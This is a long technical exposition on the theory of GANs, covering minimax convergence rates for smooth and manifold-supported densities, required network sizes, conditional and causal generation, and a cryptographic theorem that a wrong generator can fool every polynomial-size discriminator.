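To prove the lower bound, we divide the cube into cells of side $h$, start from the uniform density, and add or subtract a small ripple of height $h^\alpha$ in each cell. The ripple integrates to zero, so the total probability stays 1, and its height keeps the first $\alpha$ derivatives bounded. Each choice of signs gives a different density.

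A cell receives about $m h^d$ samples, and the ripple changes the density there by a fraction $h^\alpha$, so the evidence about its sign is of order $m h^d h^{2\alpha}$. With $h = m^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$ that evidence is a constant, so for some target every method gets the sign wrong in a fixed fraction of cells. A discriminator that rises or falls by $h^\beta$ in each of those cells, following the sign of the error, gives a gap of order $h^{\alpha+\beta}$, which matches the upper bound. Singh and colleagues use waves that extend across the whole cube instead of local ripples, and these can push the density below zero when $\alpha$ is less than $d/2$.

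The cell size measures how much detail we can estimate from the data. For $d = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, 50,000 samples give cells about 0.4 wide, so two or three fit along each side of the cube. Cells 0.1 wide require a trillion samples.

### Training on the sample, and two ways to do better

An ordinary GAN compares its output with the raw sample, which has no smoothness for training to exploit. For discriminators of smoothness $\beta$, Liang's bound is the smallest distance to the target that the generator class allows, plus a sampling error of order $m^{-\beta/d}$ or $m^{-1/2}$ times a logarithm, whichever is larger. This bound does not depend on the smoothness of the target.

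Liang's remedy is to smooth the sample before training, which replaces the sampling error with the minimax rate. One way is to add Gaussian noise to each batch of real data, as practitioners already do to stabilise training. Noise of size proportional to $m^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$ is enough when $\alpha + \beta \le 2$, as in the ten-dimensional example, ignoring effects at the edges of the cube. Smoother targets need smoothing functions that take negative values, which adding noise can't reproduce.

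Singh and colleagues state the faster rate for a GAN trained on the raw sample. For the proof they refer to an earlier draft by Liang (2017), *How Well Can Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Densities*, where the corresponding GAN uses a smoothed sample, so their theorem probably needs one too. (The draft had the right lower bound, but its upper bound would have required 128 times the data, not 64, to halve the error in the example.)

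The other remedy leaves the data alone and restricts the generator. Suppose that every generator in the class produces a density of smoothness $\alpha$, that the class contains the target, and that training uses very smooth discriminators, with $\beta = d/2$. Against these the raw sample is accurate to about $m^{-1/2}$, so by the oracle inequality the trained generator is too. Write $\Delta_z$ for the difference between the Fourier coefficients of the target and of the generated density. Hölder's inequality gives

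$$\sum_z |z|^{-2} |\Delta_z|^2 \ \le\ \Big(\sum_z |z|^{-d} |\Delta_z|^2\Big)^{\theta} \Big(\sum_z |z|^{2\alpha} |\Delta_z|^2\Big)^{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{2(\alpha+1)}{2\alpha+d} .$$

The left side is the squared distance for discriminators of smoothness 1, and that distance bounds the Wasserstein distance up to a constant. On the right, the sum raised to the power $\theta$ is the squared distance used in training, which is of order $1/m$. The other sum stays bounded because both densities are smooth. The Wasserstein error is therefore of order $m^{-\theta/2} = m^{-(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the minimax rate.

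So a weak discriminator class can be enough for an optimal result when the generator cannot produce jagged distributions. The single ReLU neurons from the earlier trade-off also seem to do better under this restriction. They control all discriminators of smoothness about $(d+3)/2$, and repeating the calculation with that number gives a rate of $m^{-(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+d+3)}$. In ten dimensions with $\alpha = 1$, halving the Wasserstein error would then take about 180 times the data, instead of 8,192 times with an unrestricted generator.

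### Adding the networks

In practice, generators and discriminators are finite networks, so a full theorem also has to include how large they must be. Chen and colleagues worked out these sizes for ReLU networks and a target distribution on a bounded convex region, whose density has smoothness $\alpha$ and stays above a positive constant. The noise has as many dimensions as the data. Their bound for discriminators of smoothness $\beta \ge 1$ has three parts.

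The generator can approximate a map $T$ that turns the noise exactly into the target. In one dimension, with uniform noise, $T$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function. Its slope is 1 divided by the density, so $T$ has one more derivative than the density. The slope stays bounded only if the density stays away from zero. In higher dimensions, optimal transport theory supplies a map that also has one more derivative than the density, provided that the region is convex. A ReLU network with about $\varepsilon_G^{-d/(\alpha+1)}$ weights, up to logarithms, comes within $\varepsilon_G$ of $T$ at every noise vector. Feeding the same noise to the network and to $T$ shows that the generated distribution is within $\varepsilon_G$ of the target in Wasserstein distance, up to a constant.

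**Discriminator.** A network with about $\varepsilon_D^{-d/\beta}$ weights can approximate every function of smoothness $\beta$ to within $\varepsilon_D$.

The covering argument gives such a network a sampling error of about $\sqrt{W/m}$, where $W$ is its number of weights. Chen and colleagues add the sampling error under the evaluation metric itself, which is $m^{-\beta/d}$.

In total, up to constants and logarithms,

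$$\mathbb{E}\, d_\beta(P,Q) \ \lesssim\ \varepsilon_G + \varepsilon_D + m^{-\beta/d} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D^{-d/\beta}/m} .$$

A larger discriminator reduces $\varepsilon_D$ but increases the last term. The two balance at $\varepsilon_D = m^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which is the theorem's rate. The networks have to grow with the data. For $d = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and 50,000 samples, the discriminator needs about 8,000 weights if the hidden constants are 1.

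For Wasserstein distance in ten dimensions this rate is $m^{-1/12}$, so halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. This is slower than the rate from copying the sample, and it does not improve when the target is smoother. Chen and colleagues attribute the absence of $\alpha$ from the rate to the use of the raw sample, which lacks the target's smoothness. The rate is also slower because the bound adds the two sampling errors. Yang's inequality takes only the smaller of the two, which improves the rate to $m^{-\beta/d}$, up to a logarithm when the $m^{-1/2}$ limit applies. His theorem holds for any target on a bounded region, with or without a density, and for noise of any dimension. The proof requires discriminators with a controlled Lipschitz constant.

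Both theorems assume that training returns the exact optimum of the objective. Yang's generator class can also come arbitrarily close to the training points, so his theorem guarantees no more for a GAN than copying those points already achieves.

### The original GAN objective

Belomestny, Moulines and colleagues (2021), in *Rates of convergence for density estimation with generative adversarial networks*, obtained a better result for the logarithmic objective of 2014. If the target density has smoothness $\alpha > 2$, then with high probability

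$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) \ \lesssim\ \Big(\frac{\log m}{m}\Big)^{\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}} ,$$

and no method can improve on this by more than the logarithm. When the densities stay between two positive constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like the mean squared difference between them. Its square root therefore shrinks at the rate $m^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, which is Liang's formula with $\beta = 0$.

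The proof gains from a feature of the logarithm. At a perfect generator the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so its logarithm doesn't vary from sample to sample and the measured loss has no sampling noise at all. Near a perfect generator the noise is small. If $x$ is the divergence of the trained generator and $p$ the total number of weights in both networks, the bound has roughly the form

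$$x \ \lesssim\ \text{approximation error} + \sqrt{x\,p/m} + p/m .$$

Solving for $x$ gives a bound equal to the approximation error plus $p/m$, up to constants, whereas the standard argument gives $\sqrt{p/m}$ in place of $p/m$. The discriminator's approximation error is also squared in this bound. With $d = 10$ and $\alpha = 3$, halving the divergence takes about 6 times the data, compared with 13 times under an earlier bound by Biau and colleagues. Each network needs about $m^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ weights, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the number of weights in the generator because training uses one fixed set of $m$ noise draws.

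The theorem places strong restrictions on the networks. They use squared ReLU activations because the generator must be differentiable for its output to have a well-behaved density. The generator must map the unit cube into itself, have bounded second derivatives, and not stretch or squeeze any direction by more than a fixed factor. The target must also come from a smooth map whose stretching stays within a factor $\Lambda$. The discriminator must be Lipschitz, and its scores must be bounded away from 0 and 1. Training must again find the exact solution.

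These conditions keep the logarithm bounded, but the hidden constants can be very large. With $\Lambda = 2$ and $d = 10$, densities can range from 1/1024 to 1024, so the allowed scores must extend down to about one in a million. A constant in the proof grows with the inverse square of that lowest score, so it exceeds $10^{12}$.

### Data near a surface

All the exponents so far depend on the dimension of the data, which makes the bounds useless for images. Chen and colleagues suggest that GANs avoid this problem because images have few underlying degrees of freedom, such as the position, shape and lighting of an object.

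A version of Yang's theorem covers this case. A set has Minkowski dimension $d^*$ if the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover it grows like $r^{-d^*}$. If the data concentrate around such a set, $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the rate, and the number of pixels affects only the constants. Stanczuk and colleagues used an estimate of about 20 for the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10. At that dimension, halving the Wasserstein error takes about a million times as much data instead of $2^{3072}$ times as much, which is still impractical.

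The same conclusion also follows from the form of the generator. Suppose that the target is the distribution of $g(z)$, where $z$ is uniform on a $k$-dimensional cube and $k$ is far smaller than the number of pixels. Each training image is then $g(z_i)$ for an unknown $z_i$, and the average of a discriminator $f$ over the images is the average of $f(g(z_i))$. If $f$ and $g$ both have smoothness $\beta$, so does $f(g(z))$, which is a function of only $k$ variables. The sampling error is therefore of order $m^{-\beta/k}$ or $m^{-1/2}$, whichever is larger. Schreuder and colleagues proved a rate of this form. Belomestny and colleagues report it as a rate for Wasserstein distance, but for $\beta > 1$ it would then be faster than the minimax rate, so the discriminators must also have smoothness $\beta$.

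The rate improves further when the density on the surface is smooth. Tang and Yang proved in 2023 that if the data have a density of smoothness $\alpha$ along a $k$-dimensional surface of smoothness $\alpha+1$, the minimax rate is again the slower of $m^{-(\alpha+\beta)/(2\alpha+k)}$ and $m^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. Their result is for discriminators in Hölder classes, whose derivatives have uniform bounds. Their estimator reconstructs the surface and searches a whole class of smooth functions, which no one can do in practice.

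Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard showed in 2024 that a Wasserstein GAN can reach this rate. Their generators are smooth maps from a torus (a cube whose opposite faces are joined) and have one more derivative than the density. Restricting the critic class makes the sampling error depend only on the dimension of the noise. The result requires the GAN to find the exact optimum and applies only to surfaces with the shape of a torus.

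### When the data come in separate pieces

The restriction to a torus reflects a limit on every generator that is a single continuous function. The usual noise distributions, Gaussian or uniform on a cube, fill a connected region, and a continuous function maps a connected region to a connected one. If the real data fall into separate clusters, a generator that reaches more than one of them must also produce some output between them.

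A fair coin with values −1 and +1 is the simplest target whose support is in separate pieces. Let the noise be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let the generator have slope at most $K$. To produce both −1 and +1, the generator must pass through all the values between them, which takes an interval of noise of length at least $2/K$. For $K \ge 2$, the smallest Wasserstein error it can achieve is $1/K$. With $K = 100$, it outputs an impossible value on at least 2% of draws, and no amount of data reduces that. Theorems that fix a bound on the generator's derivatives in advance must therefore exclude such targets, and Chen and colleagues do so explicitly by requiring the target's support to be convex.

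A connected surface can cause trouble too. A sphere is in one piece, but no smooth invertible map takes a torus to it.

Stéphanovitch (2025), in *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold*, removed the restriction by using several generators. Any smooth density on a closed surface is a mixture of local pieces, like the overlapping maps in an atlas:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] = \sum_{i} w_i\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[h(\phi_i(z))] \quad \text{for every bounded continuous } h .$$

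Here $z$ is $k$-dimensional Gaussian noise, each $\phi_i$ is a smooth map into the data space, and the $w_i$ are positive weights. To sample, one picks a map at random according to the weights and applies it to fresh noise. For the coin, two constant maps with equal weights are enough.

The resulting estimator simultaneously reaches the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every discriminator smoothness $\beta \ge 1$. The proof follows the scheme above for the cube. Training uses discriminators of smoothness $k/2$, a smooth generator class compensates for their weakness, and an interpolation inequality extends the result to Wasserstein distance. The cube calculation does not apply directly because the generated and true surfaces may not coincide, so the theorem also requires the estimated surface to be as smooth as the true one.

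It assumes that the surface is closed, has dimension at least 2, and does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. It also assumes that the density on the surface has $\alpha > 1$ and stays above a positive constant. The generators and discriminators are built from wavelets (localised waves) and are not ordinary trained networks. Stéphanovitch reports experiments on synthetic and real data in which the method matched or beat Wasserstein GANs and score-based models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

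Stéphanovitch cites proofs from 2024 that score-based models, like GANs, reach the minimax-optimal rate on unknown surfaces. The models in those proofs require training a number of separate networks that grows with $\log m$ and solving an equation numerically for each sample.

### Conditional and causal targets

Many applications need one distribution for each value of a condition, such as the possible incomes of a person with a given age and education. Park, Moon and Kim (2026) derived the rates for this problem in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss*. They assume that nearby conditions have similar distributions, so a method can pool the data from a small neighbourhood. In the simplest case, they assume that the Wasserstein distance between the distributions for two conditions is at most a constant times the distance between the conditions.

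Suppose that there are $k$ conditioning variables and that a neighbourhood has side $h$. Pooling causes an error of order $h$ and leaves about $m h^k$ samples to work with. If the rate without conditions is $m^{-a}$, balancing $h$ against $(m h^k)^{-a}$ gives

$$m^{-r}, \qquad \frac1r = \frac1a + k .$$

In the ten-dimensional example $1/a$ is 6, so each conditioning variable doubles the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error. With two variables, that factor is 256 instead of 64. The result holds for any distribution of the conditions, but it allows arbitrary generators and does not analyse GAN training. The same paper proves that the rate for unconditional Wasserstein estimation in two dimensions must include a logarithmic factor, giving $\sqrt{\log m/m}$, even for smooth densities.

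Tamano and Imaizumi (2026), in *Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning*, obtained the corresponding rates for a GAN. Their target is the distribution of an outcome, such as earnings, that a person with given characteristics would have under a given treatment. This distribution can be learned from observational data only under the standard causal-inference assumptions that treatment is as good as random among people with the same characteristics, and that every relevant combination of treatment and characteristics occurs often enough.

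An ordinary Wasserstein distance on pairs of condition and outcome is the wrong objective for conditional generation. Suppose two groups have characteristics that differ by only 0.01, and one group always has outcome 0 while the other always has outcome 1. A generator that swaps the outcomes is wrong about everyone, but the distance on pairs is only 0.01 because mass can move to the neighbouring group. Tamano and Imaizumi's distance doesn't allow mass to move between conditions. It averages the Wasserstein error within each condition, so this generator's error is 1. Their critic compares outcomes separately within each condition, or within each small cell of conditions.

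With a fixed number of conditions, the exponent is the same as for the 2024 unconditional Wasserstein GAN on which the construction builds. With continuous conditions, it follows the formula above. If a combination is ten times rarer in the data than in the population of interest, the bound is the same as for a sample one-tenth the size. The theory assumes that each outcome distribution is the image of low-dimensional noise under a smooth map, and that training finds the optimum. For continuous conditions, it covers a separate generator for each cell, and a single shared network needs an extra assumption.

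In experiments, the method had the lowest distributional error on two of three benchmarks. Its error was 0.378 on cancer data with continuous doses, against 0.401 for the next best method, and 0.209 on data from a job-training programme, against 0.293. But an optimal rate does not guarantee the best result on a particular dataset, and the method came third on an infant-health benchmark, with an error of 0.286 against 0.203 for a method based on random forests, which pools information across similar people.

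All these rates assume independent training examples. Successive measurements of a slowly changing process carry less new information than the same number of independent draws. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) treats data of this general kind, and in its inequality the sampling error shrinks only as fast as the measurements come to reflect the process's long-run distribution.

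### Can an optimal estimator copy its data?

Singh and colleagues note that if the target can be any distribution on the cube, with no smoothness or other structure assumed, the minimax rate for Wasserstein distance from $m$ samples in $d > 2$ dimensions is $m^{-1/d}$. The training sample itself achieves this rate, so in the worst case a generator that replays the training set is as good as any method can be, up to a constant.

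Smoothness changes this. If the target has a density of smoothness $\alpha > 0$ and $d > 2$, the raw sample stays at a distance of order $m^{-1/d}$ from it, whereas an optimal generator comes closer. By the triangle inequality,

$$W(Q, \hat P) \ \ge\ W(P, \hat P) - W(P, Q) ,$$

so an optimal generator must keep away from the training sample. With $d = 10$, $\alpha = 1$, a trillion samples and constants of 1, the sample is 0.063 from the target and the optimal generator 0.01, which leaves at least 0.053 between the generator and the sample.

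This distance is an average over all the generator's output and leaves room for a good deal of copying. Let a generator output an exact training example with probability $\eta$ and otherwise draw from an optimal estimate. Its error is at most

$$m^{-1/6} + \eta\, m^{-1/10} ,$$

which is only twice the optimal error when $\eta = m^{-1/15}$. For a trillion samples, that allows 16% of the output to consist of exact copies. For 50,000 samples it allows almost half.

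A generator may do little more than copy its training data even if it never repeats an example exactly. Liang's smoothed sample is a generator that picks a training point at random and adds Gaussian noise. In the ten-dimensional example, it reaches the minimax rate without any adversarial training, although it must store the whole dataset. The noise is of order $m^{-1/12}$, somewhat larger than the typical gap of $m^{-1/10}$ between neighbouring points, so the outputs spread into the space between them.

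Under total variation, a stricter distance, a generator that outputs exact copies with probability $\eta$ has an error of at least $\eta$, because a target with a density gives the training points zero probability. The generators that Belomestny and colleagues allow have bounded densities, so they cannot repeat any image with positive probability. With high probability, Stéphanovitch's estimator also has a bounded density on its surface, so the chance that an output lands within a small distance $r$ of any particular training image is at most of order $r^k$.

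## Can a generator fool every practical discriminator with unlimited data and still be wrong?

A generator that stores enough images can fool a discriminator, but the covering argument proves this only when the generator is much larger than the discriminator. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li et al., 2022) gives strong evidence that a generator can also fool a discriminator larger than itself, trained on unlimited data, and still be wrong. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, a small generator's distribution can stay a fixed Wasserstein distance from its target while no discriminator of practical size can tell the two apart.

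### Stretching a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Write bits as −1 and +1, and let $U_m$ be the uniform distribution on strings of $m$ bits. A function $G$ from $m$ bits to $d > m$ bits is pseudorandom if every Boolean circuit $C$ (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) whose size is polynomial in $m$ satisfies

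$$\big|\Pr[C(G(U_m)) = 1] - \Pr[C(U_d) = 1]\big| \ \le\ \mathrm{negl}(m) ,$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(m)$ eventually falls below 1 over any polynomial in $m$. The left side is the gap that a GAN discriminator tries to widen, with circuits as the discriminators and the seed as the noise.

The output is still far from uniform. If $d = 2m$, the seeds produce at most $2^m$ of the cube's $2^{2m}$ corners, a fraction of at most $2^{-m}$. Different corners are at least 2 apart, so at least $1 - 2^{-m}$ of the uniform distribution's mass must move a distance of at least 2 to match the output. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least $2(1 - 2^{-m})$.

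With 50 seed bits and 200 output bits, fewer than 0.2% of the corners are within 40 coordinates of one the generator can produce. The rest differ from every corner it can produce in at least 41 coordinates, so the Wasserstein distance is above 12.7. This is a large error, since two random corners are about 20 apart. The bound holds for any function of 50 bits, pseudorandom or not. Cryptography is needed only to show that efficient tests miss the error.

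A test with unlimited computing power would find it by trying every seed, but the work grows as $2^m$.

Chen, Li and colleagues rely on a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on at most $k$ seed bits, with $k$ fixed as $m$ grows. They assume that such generators exist with $d \ge m^c$ for some $c > 1$. Assuming only that ordinary pseudorandom generators exist would be weaker, but turning an arbitrary circuit into a ReLU network of similar depth can make the network's Lipschitz constant exponential in the depth. The generator would then be more complex than the discriminators it has to fool. A local generator avoids this because each output needs only a small, shallow network.

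### The theorem

Let the target $P$ be the distribution of $H(u)$, where $u$ is uniform on the cube $[0,1]^r$ and $H$ is a ReLU network of constant depth whose size and Lipschitz constant are polynomial in $m$. Suppose that $P$ is "diverse", which roughly means that no set of $2^m$ points comes close to it. If local pseudorandom generators exist, there is a ReLU generator $G$ of constant depth and polynomial size that turns $m$-dimensional Gaussian noise into a distribution $Q$ with

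$$W(P,Q) \ \ge\ \text{a positive constant}, \qquad \big|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\big| \ \le\ \mathrm{negl}(m)$$

for every ReLU discriminator $f$ whose depth, size, Lipschitz constant and number of digits per weight are polynomial in $m$. The discriminator may be deeper and far larger than the generator.

The averages are taken over the true distributions, so more data cannot help. The problem remains even when the generator class can produce the target exactly. If a class contains both $H$, which produces the target, and $G$, which is badly wrong, their losses are practically equal.

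### Building the wrong generator

For $x$ and $y$ equal to ±1, the product $xy$ equals $|x+y| - |y|$, and each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so four units can multiply two bits. Any function of $k$ bits is a weighted sum of products of those bits. A network with on the order of $k2^k$ units can therefore compute each output of a local generator, since that output depends on only $k$ bits of the seed. For $k = 5$, that is a few hundred units per output, regardless of the seed's length.

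Suppose that some Λ-Lipschitz discriminator $f$ had an average gap of $g$ between the generated and the random strings. Scores on the cube span at most $2\Lambda\sqrt d$. The gap equals the difference between the probabilities that $f$ exceeds $t$, integrated over all thresholds $t$, so at some threshold those probabilities differ by at least $g/(2\Lambda\sqrt d)$. A polynomial-size circuit can check whether $f$ exceeds that threshold. If $g$ were not negligible, this circuit would be a successful test against the pseudorandom generator, which the assumption rules out. (Chen, Li and colleagues prove this step in a slightly different way.)

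Ten random bits, read as the digits of a binary fraction, give a number uniform on the multiples of 1/1024 in $[0,1)$. Its Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ is at most 1/1024, and each additional bit halves this bound. Chen, Li and colleagues split the pseudorandom string into blocks, turn each block into one such number and feed the numbers into $H$. The wrong generator is therefore the perfect generator run on pseudorandom numbers instead of random ones.

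If a discriminator $f$ could tell the resulting images from real ones, then $f(H(\cdot))$, applied to the numbers made from the bits, would be a polynomial-size discriminator for the bits. The previous step rules this out, apart from the rounding error.

**From bits to Gaussian noise.** The function

$$h(x) = \max(x/\xi + 1,\, 0) - \max(x/\xi - 1,\, 0) - 1$$

equals −1 below $-\xi$ and +1 above $\xi$, with a steep ramp between. Applied to each Gaussian coordinate, it produces a fair random bit unless the coordinate lands on the ramp. With 100 coordinates and $\xi = 0.0001$, the chance that any of them does is below 1%. The generator is now continuous and can output infinitely many images, but it puts nearly all its probability on at most $2^m$ of them.

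The short statement of the theorem doesn't show how its constants depend on one another. A steep enough discriminator can detect rounding to multiples of 1/1024. For example, a sawtooth of slope 2,048 that is 0 at every multiple and 1 halfway between them averages 0 on the rounded numbers and 1/2 on uniform ones. The generator therefore needs a finer grid than the discriminators can resolve. Finer rounding adds little to the network's size, but the ramp must also become narrower, and the generator's Lipschitz constant grows in inverse proportion to the error allowed. A generator of polynomial steepness can fool all discriminators up to a steepness fixed in advance. To fool discriminators of every polynomial steepness at once, the generator in this construction, which starts from Gaussian noise, must be steeper than any polynomial.

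### Which targets qualify

A distribution is $(N,\beta)$-diverse if every distribution on at most $N$ points is at least $\beta$ away from it in Wasserstein distance. The theorem requires this for $N = 2^m$ and a constant $\beta$. The uniform distribution on the cube $[0,1]^d$ is $(N,1/2)$-diverse for $N$ up to $\tfrac12 (d/18)^{d/2}$, which is about $2^{122}$ for $d = 100$. A generator with 100 seed bits is therefore at least 1/2 away from this uniform distribution, even though the noise and the output have the same dimension.

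Chen, Li and colleagues also proved that a network with random weights almost always turns uniform noise into a diverse distribution if it uses leaky ReLU activations, has constant depth and makes each layer at least 10% wider than the one before. They call diversity a mild condition and expect any reasonable distribution of real images to meet it, since real images do not cluster around a few pictures.

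That conclusion seems premature for data with few degrees of freedom. If images have about 20 intrinsic dimensions, then, ignoring constants, $10^{20}$ well-chosen points (about $2^{66}$) are enough to put every image within a tenth of the data's diameter of one of them. A generator with a larger error than that can use at most about 66 random bits. A seed that short gives little protection against a test with enough computing power, and the theorem describes only what happens as $m$ grows.

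### A trial with fifty bits

Chen, Li and colleagues tested the idea on a candidate that the cryptographer Oded Goldreich proposed. For each output bit, one chooses a few seed positions at random, once and for all, and applies a fixed rule to the bits there. They used the Tri-Sum-And rule, which in 0/1 notation is

$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus x_4 x_5 ,$$

where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. Without the product, each output would be a linear equation in the seed, and anyone could solve for the seed by elimination. According to Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2017), in *Minimizing the Complexity of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator*, rules on four or fewer bits are insecure when the output is polynomially longer than the seed, so five is the minimum.

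The generator mapped a 50-bit seed to 200 output bits, and the target was the uniform distribution on 200 bits. Four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each, were trained on the standard logarithmic objective in batches of 128. The reported test loss is zero for a discriminator that always answers 1/2 and negative for a useful one. All four networks' losses stayed above zero throughout training, so they did slightly worse than always answering 1/2, even though the Wasserstein distance between the generator's output and the target is above 12.7.

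A purpose-built test would succeed at this size. Guessing the bits that appear in many products makes those products linear, so elimination can recover the rest of the seed. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites an upper bound of $m^2/(2d) + 1$ on the expected number of guessed bits, which here is 7. That leaves about 128 small linear systems to solve. A truly random string would almost never have a seed that reproduces it, so the test can tell the two apart. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training did not find a test that exists. It provides little evidence about whether polynomial-size tests fail on long seeds, as the theorem assumes.

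### How safe is the assumption?

Chen, Li and colleagues list several families of algorithms that provably fail against Goldreich's construction, including linear-algebraic attacks, backtracking searches and statistical query methods. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) proves outright that, with a suitable rule, the generator withstands every test that reads the output once with a small enough memory. A GAN discriminator holds the whole image at once, so this proof does not cover it.

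*Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) notes that subexponential-time tests exist for local generators whose output grows faster than the seed, and that rules of the Tri-Sum-And type fail once the output exceeds about the square of the seed length. Yang, Guo and colleagues solved parameter sets meant to need $2^{128}$ operations in about $2^{78}$. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks on Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving*, attacked a different family of rules. Such attacks force designers to use longer seeds, but they would refute the assumption only if they ran in time polynomial in the seed length for every local rule.

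A larger challenge came in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. For formulas with $n$ variables and a fixed number of variables per clause, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial. Checking whether some seed of a local generator produces a given string is a problem of this form, with the seed bits as variables, so the algorithm can also test for pseudorandomness. But its running time grows faster than any polynomial, so it does not refute the assumption.

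The assumption implies P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for NP problems could search for the seed. A proof of P ≠ NP would not establish the assumption, which requires the search to be hard for typical strings and not only for the worst ones. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in November that a proof of P ≠ NP now seemed close. He was also virtually certain that AI companies held unpublished results that break cryptographic systems, though he did not know which systems. If those results break local generators, the theorem would lose the assumption it rests on, but this would not show that polynomial-size discriminators are always enough.

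### Why an outright proof is hard

Chen, Li and colleagues also showed that doing without the assumption would yield new lower bounds on the size of circuits, a problem on which progress had been slow for decades. The bounds would follow from an explicit generator that maps $m$ uniform noise values to $d$ outputs, with $d$ at least a constant times $m \log m$, together with a proof that no ReLU network of constant depth, polynomial steepness and size slightly more than proportional to $d$ can distinguish its output from the uniform distribution on the cube.

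The circuits consist of threshold gates, which output +1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value and −1 otherwise. The ramp function $h$ imitates such a gate with two ReLU units. Any threshold circuit that could recognise the generator's rounded output would therefore give a ReLU network of similar depth and size that recognises the generator, so a proof that no such network exists also rules out such a circuit. Replacing each noise value with about $\log m$ bits makes the rounded generator a pseudorandom generator with a seed of order $m \log m$ bits.

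Suppose a string is equally likely to be random or generated, and the problem is to decide whether any seed produces it. The answer is no for nearly all random strings and yes for every generated one. A circuit that answered correctly noticeably more than half the time could distinguish random strings from generated ones, which the proof has ruled out, so the problem is hard on average for these circuits. It is also in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because a proposed seed can be checked by running the generator on it.

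The known lower bounds for such circuits are weak. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that computing the parity of $n$ bits with threshold circuits of depth $D$ takes at least about $n^{1 + c^{-D}}$ wires, with $c$ about 2.41. For a million inputs and depth 5, that is only about 1.2 million wires. The problem page *TC0 wires* listed no better constant as of August 2026. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, proved a much larger bound of nearly $n^{2.5}$ gates, but only for depth two. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) faces the same obstacle for neural networks. Because a few ReLU units can imitate a threshold gate, strong lower bounds for deep ReLU networks with yes/no outputs would also give lower bounds for threshold circuits.

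Chen, Li and colleagues remark that a proof for generators would even separate TC⁰ (constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits) from NC¹ (logarithmic-depth circuits of ordinary gates). They rely on Chen and Tell's *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits "Just Beyond" Known Lower Bounds* (2018), which shows that slightly better lower bounds for certain NC¹-complete functions would suffice. However, the hard function here is only known to be in NP, so the remark seems to need a further step.

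Proving lower bounds may not stay this difficult. Aaronson describes AI-generated proofs of several major ones from late 2026. One shows that multiplying $n \times n$ matrices takes more than roughly $n^2$ operations, which he had not expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Others prove VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

### Look-alikes without cryptography

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008) had shown earlier, without any unproved assumption, that efficient look-alikes exist for a wide range of distributions. Their result, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, covers any distribution on $n$-bit strings in which no string has probability above $2^{-(n-k)}$. For any circuit size $S$ and error $\varepsilon$, some circuit of size $S$ times a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $2^k$ samples a distribution that no circuit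 of size $S$ can distinguish from the target by more than $\varepsilon$.

As in the covering argument, their sampler is larger than the tests it fools, whereas the generator of Chen, Li and colleagues is much simpler than its discriminators. The sampled distribution has at least $n-k$ bits of entropy, so it keeps the target's guaranteed variety, while the output of the cryptographic generator lies almost entirely on $2^m$ points. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) goes further in one respect by constructing simulators that fool even polynomially larger tests. The result concerns random yes/no answers to given inputs, not whole samples, and the tests may still have a small constant advantage.

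### What the theorem means for GANs

The theorem proves that a bad optimum exists but does not show how training would reach it. Chen, Li and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce such a generator, and they suggest that the training dynamics may avoid these solutions.

The theorem is also consistent with the guarantees for restricted generator classes. The invertible networks of Bai and colleagues satisfy restricted approximability because a small network can invert the generator and compute the density of its output. The wrong generator is not invertible, since it is flat outside its narrow ramps and sends many noise vectors to the same image. Under the theorem's assumption, no polynomial-size network can recover even the seed bits from its output. The convergence rates for smooth densities do not contradict the theorem either, because their discriminators are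 either whole classes of smooth functions or networks whose size grows exponentially with the dimension. Such a discriminator could detect the wrong generator, but nobody could train one on images.

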